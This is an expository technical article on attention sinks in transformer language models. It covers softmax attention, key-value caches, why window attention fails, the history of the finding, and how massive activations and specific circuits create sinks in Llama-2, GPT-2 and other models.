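# Attention Sinks: Why Language Models Attend to Their First Tokens and Fail When Those Tokens Leave the Cache

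## Attention, the key-value cache and the problem of endless text

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from later tokens in a language model's input, although its content is of little use to them. In many models the sink is the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the pattern in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to run existing models on text of unlimited length. Both the pattern and the difficulty of handling endless text come from how a model computes attention and stores the results.

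### From text to attention weights

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. The models discussed here are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original base model), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

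Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Each block adds its output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of its residual stream there. What a layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

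The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. From each token's hidden state a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information flows between the two, and the value is the information that flows. For the token at position i and a token at position j, the head first computes an attention score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their dimension d:

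sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the components of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the large scores of high-dimensional heads would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

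aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The output of the head for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

Both sums stop at i because of the causal mask. The model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Without the mask, a model in training could simply read the token it is supposed to predict. (Papers sometimes write "attention score" for the number after the softmax as well. The score is properly the number before it, the weight the share after it.)

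In the three-token text "The cat sat", the query of "sat" in some head might score 2 against "The", 1 against "cat" and 0 against "sat" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weights sum to one whatever the scores are, because the softmax always divides by the total. If all three scores were −10, each weight would be one third, the same as if all three were +10, because only the differences between scores matter. A head therefore cannot give zero weight to every token. The sum has two terms for "cat" and only one for "The", so the first token of a text always puts a weight of exactly 1 on itself.

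Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there, so a large attention weight does not always have a large effect. If a token's value vector is close to zero, a head can place most of its weight on that token and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Word order

The score formula doesn't depend on the positions of the two tokens, so the model needs another source of information about order. Relative position schemes make the score depend on the distance between the tokens. The most common is the rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *RoFormer*, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* as a core component of modern transformers. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates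 each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The vectors keep their length, and the angle between query and key changes only with the difference between their positions. If a pair rotates by 10 degrees per position, a query at position 12 has rotated by 120 degrees and a key at position 9 by 90, a gap of 30 degrees. If both tokens move a thousand positions later, the gap is still 30 degrees. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, as derived in EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*.

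ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, is simpler. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) leaves the queries and keys unchanged and reduces each attention score by the distance between the tokens times a fixed slope. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A token ten places back has its score reduced by 5 in the first head, which divides its exponential by about 148, and by 0.04 in the last head, which has little effect. As a result, some heads attend mostly to the latest words, while others can attend to much earlier ones. Of the four open model families that Xiao and colleagues tested, Llama-2, Falcon and Pythia use rotary embeddings and MPT uses ALiBi.

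### The key-value cache

A language model generates text one token at a time, appending each predicted token to the input and running again. Because of the causal mask, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The program can therefore store them for every layer and head in a key-value cache, and at each step compute the query, key and value of only the newest token. The cache doesn't store old queries because later tokens don't use them. With t tokens already in the text, caching reduces the attention work for the next token from the order of t², when everything is recomputed, to the order of t, as Poudel (2025) explains in *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs*.

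What the cache saves in computation it costs in memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size for a single text as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in a family that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number this comes to 524,288 bytes for every token, and Poudel accordingly puts the cache for 2,048 tokens at about 1 GiB. A long text soon outweighs the model itself: *PackKV* (2025) reports that CodeLlama-7B, a relative of the same size, needs 50 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens and 14 GB for its own parameters.

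Newer designs use less memory per token. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so a token needs 0.33 MB, compared with 0.82 MB in the much smaller Llama-2-13B. Yet by Singh's figures, a single text of 128,000 tokens still fills 42 GB, and one of a million tokens fills 328 GB, more than four of NVIDIA's 80 GB H100 processors can hold. The six architectures in his comparison differ by a factor of up to 12 in memory per token, but in all of them the cache grows in proportion to the text. A larger cache also slows generation, because the processor has to read the whole cache for every token it generates.

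The direct way to limit the cache's size is to evict tokens, which means deleting their keys and values. An evicted token drops out of the softmax sum, and no later token can attend to it.

### Perplexity

Researchers usually compare ways of running a model on long text by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the text. They feed the model a text and record, at each position, the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

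Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 at the first position, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text. EleutherAI reports a loss of 2.173, or a perplexity of 8.784, for a model of about 1.5 billion parameters early in its training.

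A very bad guess raises perplexity sharply. If the third probability in the example had been 1/8,000 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would have been 40. But because perplexity is an average over all tokens, it can stay low when a model mispredicts the few that depend on something said many pages earlier.

### Text without end

Language models are trained on text up to a fixed length. For Llama-2 the limit is 4,096 tokens, which a chat assistant in use all day will exceed. The conversations in Poudel's tests, many of them more than 30 turns long, exceeded the 8,192-token limit of Llama 3 8B. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer produce even longer texts, which Singh estimates at 100,000 to a million tokens, compared with about a thousand before.

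Xiao and colleagues call this kind of use streaming. The model has to keep predicting over a text with no fixed end, and the resources needed for each new token must not keep growing. One obstacle is that the cache grows. The other is that at token 5,000, a model trained on 4,096 tokens has to handle distances between tokens that never occurred in its training. It can still compute predictions because, as Press and colleagues point out, the functions in a transformer layer accept any number of vectors, but this does not guarantee that the predictions will be good.

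Before 2023, there were three standard ways of running a trained model on such a text. Let T be the length of the whole text and L the length of a window, which is normally no longer than the training texts.

Dense attention keeps every earlier token in the cache, and each new token attends to all of them. The number of scores per token grows with the length of the text, T, so the total work grows with T² and memory grows with T.

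Window attention keeps only the L most recent tokens in the cache, evicting the oldest when a new one arrives. The model computes at most L attention scores per token, so the total for a text of T tokens grows with T × L, and memory stays constant once the window is full. The model does not recompute the entries that remain in the cache. Above the first layer, it computed them from hidden states that already held information from older tokens, so the cache still contains some information from evicted tokens even though new tokens cannot attend to them directly.

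Sliding window with re-computation removes these leftovers. For each new token, it runs the last L tokens through all the layers from scratch, as if they were a complete text, and uses only the prediction at the last position. The keys and values therefore reflect nothing outside the window. Each new token requires attention among all L tokens, on the order of L² scores, so the total grows with T × L².

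The differences are large in practice. The table gives approximate figures for a million-token text and a 4,096-token window, using the cache sizes of Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Tokens in the cache | Growth of total work | Scores computed by one head | Cache at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | All | T² | 500 billion | 524 GB |
| Window attention | Last L | T × L | 4 billion | 2 GB |
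| Sliding window with re-computation | Last L, rebuilt for every token | T × L² | 8.4 trillion | 2 GB |

At this length, re-computation requires about 17 times as many attention scores as dense attention, and it requires more until the text reaches L² tokens, or nearly 17 million. But it needs little memory, and the model never has to process a text longer than those it trained on. Window attention needs just as little memory and about one two-thousandth as many scores as re-computation, which made it the natural first choice for streaming.

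## How the pattern was found

Researchers coined the term "attention sink" in 2023 while investigating why window attention fails badly on the language models of that year. Two groups had already noticed the pattern in 2019, when researchers were looking through attention weights for signs of grammar, such as an object that attends to its verb. The two groups found that much of the attention went to tokens with no part in the grammar of the sentence.

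### Separators in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a transformer that Google researchers had trained to fill in missing words, in *What Does BERT Look At?* BERT has no causal mask, so a token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Besides the text, its input contains a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage.

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long, and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Each segment consisted of two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. If every token spread its attention evenly, the two separators together would receive about 1.6% of it. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half. Heads in the early layers favored the classification token instead, and heads in the deepest layers favored periods and commas.

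BERT's separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. This is evidence against one possible reason for the pattern, that BERT stores a summary of each passage in its separator for other tokens to read. A token that gathers a summary should attend broadly over the passage.

The behavior of individual heads suggested another reason. In one head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. The head picks the right word for 86.8% of direct objects, while always picking the word two places to the left is right for 40.0%. Words that aren't nouns have no such verb, and in this head they mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, whenever their specialty does not apply to the current token.

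If so, a change in the weight on a separator should hardly affect BERT's predictions. To check this, they computed how fast the loss L changes with each attention weight. By the formula for a head's output, this gradient is

∂L/∂aᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight is small if the value vector vⱼ is short or points in a direction that makes no difference to the loss. Clark and colleagues found very small gradients for attention to the separators from layer 5 onward, where that attention becomes high. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a later review of research on BERT, similarly reports that the special tokens look less prominent when researchers account for the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply.

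A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in one weight while the others stay the same. Eviction removes a token from the softmax altogether, and the remaining tokens take over its entire share, so we can't determine the effect of eviction from a gradient.

To explain why BERT uses these tokens, Clark and colleagues pointed out that the two markers appear in every input and that training never masks them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". A separately trained version of BERT that ignores capital letters behaved similarly, so the pattern was unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

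### The first token in GPT-2

Like the models in later work on streaming, GPT-2 predicts the next token and has a causal mask. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, examined attention in its smallest version, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence. Some heads gave it more than 97% of their attention, while heads in the initial layers gave it little.

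Part of the first token's large share arises because early tokens have few tokens to attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first, so the first token would receive more than an equal share even if every token spread its attention evenly. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens. In a sentence of 28 tokens, even attention would give the first token about 14% of the total, but the measured share was four times as large.

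Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention". They took it to mean that tokens attended to the first token by default when nothing else in the sentence was relevant, much as Clark and colleagues had supposed for BERT's separators. They also connected it with studies showing that individual heads may have little impact on a model's performance. One of their visualizations split a head's attention scores into the contributions of individual query and key coordinates. In a layer 8 head that attends to items in lists, they identified one coordinate that helped direct attention to the first token.

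After measuring null attention, Vig and Belinkov excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative. For example, when they calculated how widely a head spreads its attention, they left out the first token and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They also dropped every token that put more than 90% of its attention on that first token. This made sense for a study of syntax, and it was common practice. *A Primer in BERTology* notes that many studies of attention exclude special tokens.

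Clark and colleagues and Vig and Belinkov published their papers at the same workshop, BlackboxNLP in Florence, in August 2019. Clark and colleagues found that BERT attended to particular kinds of token, some of them at the end of a passage, while Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2 attended to the start of the sentence, whatever word was there. The difference between attending to a kind of token and attending to a position became important again four years later.

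### The failure of window attention

In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao of MIT was an intern at Meta, studying how a language model could handle conversations longer than its training texts. He describes this work in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (August 2025). Window attention, which seemed the obvious solution, failed as soon as the first few tokens left the cache, and models that had been writing coherent text began to produce nonsense.

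Xiao and colleagues located the failure by plotting perplexity along a text of 20,000 tokens. For the Llama-2 models, they set the window at 2,048 tokens, half the length of the training texts. With dense attention, perplexity stayed low until the text exceeded the training length. With window attention, it rose sharply earlier, when the text outgrew the cache. Losing just the first token was enough to cause the rise.

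Unfamiliar distances cannot have caused this failure. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a query is never more than 2,047 positions away from a key, and Llama-2 was trained on distances up to 4,095. The number of tokens in the softmax was also within the range used in training. The change was in which tokens the cache contained.

Xiao found this puzzling because the first tokens often carry very little information. They may include a beginning-of-sequence token or a word like "the" or "a". They are also thousands of tokens back by the time the text outgrows the cache.

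### The attention maps

To see how the models attended to these tokens, Xiao and colleagues drew attention maps for Llama-2-7B. An attention map is a grid for one head, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. They averaged the maps over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the bottom two layers, attention was mostly local and was highest for recent tokens. In the layers above, the first token dominated across layers and heads. Maps for sentences of 128 tokens and for the much larger Llama-2-70B were similar.

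These maps show attention scores rather than weights, and a high score in a short sentence doesn't guarantee a large weight in a long text. Suppose the first token's score is 2.71 higher than the others', which are all equal. The exponential of 2.71 is about 15, so in a 16-token sentence the first token receives as much attention as the other 15 together. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the same lead would give it only 15/(15 + 4,095) of the attention, or less than 0.4%. It would need a lead of 8.3 to receive half.

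Xiao and colleagues therefore checked long texts separately, this time using attention weights. They took 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the full training length of Llama-2, and measured how much attention the last token gave to the first in each layer, averaged over the heads. Outside the bottom two layers, the share was high, often more than half. If attention were spread equally, each token would receive about 0.02%. So the last token attends strongly to the first even with thousands of other tokens between them.

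This gave reason to suspect that losing the first token caused the collapse. If a token holds half of a head's attention, evicting it halves the sum that the softmax divides by, which doubles the weights of all the remaining tokens.

### Where the name comes from

Xiao took the name from graph theory. A directed graph is a set of points connected by arrows, and a sink is a point with arrows leading in but none leading out. In attention, the points are tokens, and each token has arrows to the tokens it attends to. In a model with a causal mask, the first token has no arrow to any other token, so it would be a sink in this sense even if it received little attention. In Llama-2, it received a surprising amount. BERT has no causal mask, but its separators are also close to being sinks because they attend almost entirely to themselves and each other.

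The image of a sink can mislead, because information in a transformer moves from the token that receives attention to the token that gives it. A token with a large attention weight could therefore be an important source of information. It is a sink in the sense of a drain only if its value vectors add little to the tokens that attend to it.

### Four newlines

Xiao and colleagues thought a model might depend on its first tokens either because their meaning was important or because the model had learned to favor their position. To find out which, they replaced the first four tokens of a text with newline characters, which carry almost no meaning.

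The experiment used Llama-2-13B and the first book in the test set of PG19, a collection of long books. The book has about 65,000 tokens. In the table, x+y means a cache that holds the first x tokens and the y most recent ones, so all three caches have room for 1,024 tokens. The last column gives the average loss per token.

| Cache | Perplexity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0+1024 (window attention) | 5158.07 | 8.55 |
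| 4+1020 | 5.40 | 1.69 |
| 4+1020, with newlines as the four initial tokens | 5.60 | 1.72 |

Dense attention had a perplexity of 5641 on this book, according to the conference slides of Xiao and colleagues, which was no better than window attention. Replacing the four oldest of the 1,024 recent tokens with the four initial tokens lowered perplexity to 5.40. Four newlines at the start worked almost as well, reducing the average loss by 99.5% as much as the original tokens did.

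The paper reports that when newlines replaced the initial tokens, the model still attended heavily to the newlines. It concludes that the position of the initial tokens matters more than their meaning.

The experiment clearly supports half of this conclusion. The model doesn't need the original words, since it predicted the rest of the book nearly as well without them. (The small remaining difference may reflect the loss of the original words or some peculiarity of newlines. One book and one substitute are not enough to tell.)

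The experiment is weaker evidence that position matters, because a token can have very little meaning and still be of a special kind. Newlines are common and separate pieces of text, like the periods and commas that attracted so much attention in BERT's deepest layers. If newlines can also act as sinks elsewhere in a text, the experiment replaced the initial tokens with four especially suitable ones, and it could have succeeded because of their position, their type, or both.

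Two other observations favor position as the explanation. One is the failure of window attention. A stretch of 1,024 tokens from a book contains plenty of punctuation and usually some newlines, yet the perplexity was above 5,000, so having such tokens in the cache was evidently not enough to prevent the failure. This argument is incomplete, because if only the earliest newline or period in a text becomes a sink, window attention would have evicted that one too.

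Xiao and colleagues also note that the first token in each piece of Llama-2's training text was mostly random. The developers placed a beginning-of-sequence token before each paragraph but cut the text into training pieces afterward, so a piece could begin almost anywhere. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to use one particular token as the sink, but every piece had a first position.

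A cleaner test would vary the position and the kind of token separately. It would compare ordinary words such as "river" or "seven" in the first four positions with newlines that the model had read in the middle of the text. The newline experiment covers only one combination, newlines in the first four positions. It shows that nearly meaningless initial tokens can still serve as attention sinks, but not that every kind of token would serve equally well.

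Models like Llama-2 use rotary embeddings, which encode only the distances between tokens. For later tokens anywhere in the text to attend selectively to the first one, something in the first token's hidden state must distinguish it.

### LM-Infinite and the question of priority

In August 2023, a month before the paper that named the sink, *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented evidence that hidden states do carry such information. The paper examined why language models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. Its first author, Chi Han of the University of Illinois, also did the work as an intern at Meta.

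Han and colleagues had considered the same simple solution, letting each token attend only to its nearest neighbors. They reported that it "does not work" and made the models worse even on shorter texts. To find out why, they took the hidden states that the first layer of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, produces for the first 4,096 tokens of a text, and projected them onto a plane. Tokens from different parts of the text fell in different regions of the plot, although LLaMA's position scheme encodes only distances between tokens. If a window leaves out the initial tokens, the model can't attend to anything in their region. Han and colleagues conjectured that a model needs those tokens to function normally, and designed their method to keep them.

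Han and colleagues had therefore published the advice to keep the initial tokens before Xiao and colleagues did. Han and colleagues conjectured that the tokens should be kept because they carry information about position, not because surplus attention has to go somewhere. They supported this with the arrangement of hidden states rather than the amount of attention that the initial tokens receive.

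Xiao and colleagues describe *LM-Infinite* as concurrent work with a similar method, and claim to have discovered the attention sink themselves. They were not the first to observe the pattern, since Vig and Belinkov had measured it in GPT-2 in 2019. Their 2023 paper cites neither that study nor the one by Clark and colleagues, although it does mention Evan Miller's proposal to alter the softmax and related observations from research on storing models at lower numerical precision. In a 2025 account, MIT HAN Lab acknowledges that the phenomenon "wasn't entirely new" and credits the work on BERT.

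Xiao and colleagues' contribution was to connect two lines of work. Researchers studying attention had known since 2019 that the first token received a large share of it, and had treated this as noise to filter out. Han and colleagues knew that a model needs its initial tokens when it processes long text. Xiao and colleagues proposed that the model needs these tokens because of the attention they receive.

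## How the first token comes to draw attention, and what this does for the model

A head's attention weights have to add up to one, even when the current token's query matches nothing in the text. Most explanations of the sink start from this constraint. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes sink tokens as a reservoir for the attention that a head cannot use.

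If all the keys match the query equally badly, the head spreads its weight evenly and adds the average of all the values to the residual stream, which is no use to later layers. The head can avoid this if some token has a key that scores higher than the others and a value close to zero.

The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. The 499 tokens before position 500, by contrast, can't attend to the token there. Each token can also attend to itself, but this has almost no effect only if its own value vector is close to zero, and later tokens may need the information in that vector.

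This argument explains why a model would benefit from a sink at the start of the text, but not how the network builds one or how a model with rotary embeddings can tell the first token from the others.

### A massive activation in the early layers

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the hidden states of many models contain a few very large values. They call a coordinate a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. The table gives the four largest sizes and the median for one hidden state from each of three models.

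| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 468 | 0.3 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens to find out where these massive activations occur. In Llama-2-7B, they occur in only two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or newline. In Llama-2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT, they occur only at the first token, whatever it is. In Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

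Xiao and colleagues ran their newline experiment on Llama-2-13B, and it left open whether newlines worked because of their position or because they are a special kind of token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations separately by placing each token of a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama-2-13B, 31,889 of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and most of the exceptions were rare characters that the model had hardly seen in training. Tokens rarely produced massive activations at later positions. The test measured activations rather than attention, but it strongly suggests that position is what matters in this model.

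The massive activations of Llama-2-7B first appear in the output of layer 2. This fits the attention maps of Xiao and colleagues, in which the first token dominates in all layers except the bottom two.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values to a single feed-forward block. In Llama models, this block multiplies its input by two different matrices, multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate, and combines the products with a third matrix. (A smooth function also acts on one of the two results, but it leaves the tokens in question almost unchanged.) The output therefore grows with the square of the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, it is approximately

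output ≈ λ (u · x)²

where x is the token's normalized hidden state, u is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number that differs from coordinate to coordinate. If x lies twice as far along u, the output is four times as large. These coordinates share nearly the same u, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions. The values for Llama-2-7B in the table fit this description. The ratio of the first to the second is 1.69 and that of the third to the fourth is 1.68, as one would expect if two tokens carried the same pattern at different strengths.

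The first token reaches the direction u because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear function to it in every text, and training can shape this function to turn almost any token toward u. At later positions the attention block mixes in other tokens, and the result rarely points toward u. Periods and newlines are partial exceptions because in several early heads they attend mostly to themselves, almost as a first token does.

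A model with rotary embeddings can recognize the start of a text without a position vector, because only the first token has no other token to attend to.

Once the massive activation is in the residual stream, it stays there until a late block adds values of about the same size and the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32. Phi-2 and OPT build up the massive activation differently, with values that grow gradually over many layers (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*).

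### A nearly fixed key and a small value

Before each attention block, a Llama model normalizes the hidden state h of every token, dividing it by its length and multiplying it by the square root of its dimension d:

x = √d · h / ‖h‖

Normalization gives an ordinary token coordinates with a typical size of about 1. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507 over different texts, so its hidden state has a length of about 2,968. Normalization rescales that length to 64, the square root of the vector's dimension, 4,096. This turns the two values into roughly 55 and −32, and a coordinate of 0.2 into 0.004. Because of the massive activations, normalization shrinks the rest of the vector almost to zero, including any information about the token's meaning.

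The head computes the key from this normalized vector. Since only two coordinates matter, the key is close to a fixed sum of two learned vectors, so it hardly changes from one text to the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of these tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's space, which has 128 dimensions in Llama-2-7B. The queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens in heads with a sink, but not in heads without one.

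Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 of Llama-2-7B onward, attention scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. After the softmax, the tokens with massive activations received most of the attention.

A token can have a large key and a small value, because the head computes the two with different matrices. The key matrix can turn the two massive coordinates into a strong match while the value matrix maps them to almost nothing. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call this small value a "value-state drain" in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, summarizing the earlier work on massive activations, add that such tokens make nearly the same contribution to the head's output for every token that attends to them. The sink is therefore better thought of as adding a small constant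 than exactly zero.

To test whether models depend on massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Setting them to zero in Llama-2-13B raised perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 4.88 to 5,729. In Llama-2-7B, setting four numbers to zero made perplexity infinite. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect.

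Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts also had almost no effect, leaving perplexity at 4.88 in Llama-2-13B and 5.47 in Llama-2-7B. The models evidently depend on these values being large, but not on any information in them about the particular text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to the bias terms of a neural network, constants that a layer adds regardless of its input.

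### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 can recognize the first token more directly because it adds a learned vector for each position to the input. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters, uses the first position's vector to create a sink.

In GPT-2, each head's query is the sum of a part computed from the token and a learned constant b, the query bias. A token's attention score for position j therefore includes the term b · kⱼ, which is the same for every attending token. If the first token's key points in the direction of b, this term raises the first token's score for every query.

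The first layer's feed-forward block causes the first token to draw attention. It transforms the token's position vector into a signal with very large values in three coordinates. In almost all layers, the product of the query bias and key matrix is most sensitive to these three coordinates. The residual stream carries the signal to later layers.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among movie reviews, math problems and computer code. They disabled or swapped parts of the circuit and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token in layers 4 to 11. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be about 0.034.

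| Change to the model | Attention to first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Exchange the transformed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Exchange their original position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Delete the first token's word vector | 0.561 | 99.7% |
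| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Disable the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Disable the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

In the output of the first feed-forward block, exchanging the original position vectors has little effect on the sink, but exchanging the transformed signals removes it from the first token. Later layers must therefore be responding to the transformed signal. Deleting the word vector has no effect, so the sink in GPT-2 does not depend on which word comes first.

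Some of the other changes are less specific to the sink mechanism. Removing the feed-forward blocks disables much more than that mechanism, so the drop to 50.3% is weak evidence about this particular circuit. Nearly half of the attention to the first token remains when the query bias is removed, so something else also directs attention there.

Llama-2 has neither GPT-2's query bias nor its learned position vectors, but it still has sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a model can develop a sink during training from whatever parts its architecture provides. If so, a new model built without one of those parts may still develop a sink another way.

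### Sinks without massive activations

Setting massive activations to zero showed that Llama-2 depends on them after training, but not whether a model has to develop them in order to have a sink. To find out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They reported the sink rate, the share of attention heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.3.

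| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalizing each block's output prevents the block from writing a huge value into the residual stream. This reduced the largest activation by as much as 98% but changed the sink rate little. With DynamicTanh, in which one coordinate can't suppress the others, more heads had sinks than before. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, but they aren't required.

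A larger activation does not necessarily produce more sinks, either. When the researchers turned off weight decay, a standard method of keeping a network's weights small during training, the largest activation tripled to 12,275 but the sink rate fell to 33.8%.

The size of the heads mattered more. With 8 dimensions per head, only 4.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 46.0% at 128 dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the keys, since a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

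Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, provide evidence from models that companies had already trained. They looked for the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, this was layer 3 for 10 of their prompts and layer 7 for the other 40. By a strict criterion, the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, so the sink formed before the massive activation in the group of 10.

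Yang and Song looked for an earlier sign in the hidden states of all the tokens together. They put the states in a matrix with one row per token, subtracted the average row, and calculated the singular values, which measure how much the tokens differ along each of several perpendicular directions. They compared prompts only within the same model and at the same layer, to avoid simply predicting that sinks form at a certain depth.

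Current attention patterns alone predicted whether a sink would form in the next layer with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is perfect. Adding summaries of the singular values raised this to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the hidden states helped predict a sink two to three layers before it formed, but not four. The advantage was less certain on 372 new Qwen3 prompts, where the estimated gain at exactly two layers was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

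They then changed the singular values directly and compared the results with random changes of the same size. They made the changes after a layer had computed its attention, so any effect would have to appear in later layers. The targeted change reduced later sink strength by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, and increased it by 0.056 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The effects are small and differ in direction. They support the idea that the arrangement of the hidden states influences the sink, but they don't identify a single quantity that controls it.

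### Heads with nothing to add

The way the sink is built suggests that its purpose is to let an attention head do nothing, as Clark and colleagues proposed for the separator tokens in BERT.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the text they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector in this head and the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest. The head therefore makes a large change to the residual stream after an apostrophe and a very small one elsewhere.

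This head is in the first layer, so it can't rely on a massive activation from an earlier one. It probably doesn't need to, because Gemma's beginning-of-sequence token is always the same and the head can detect it from its original vector.

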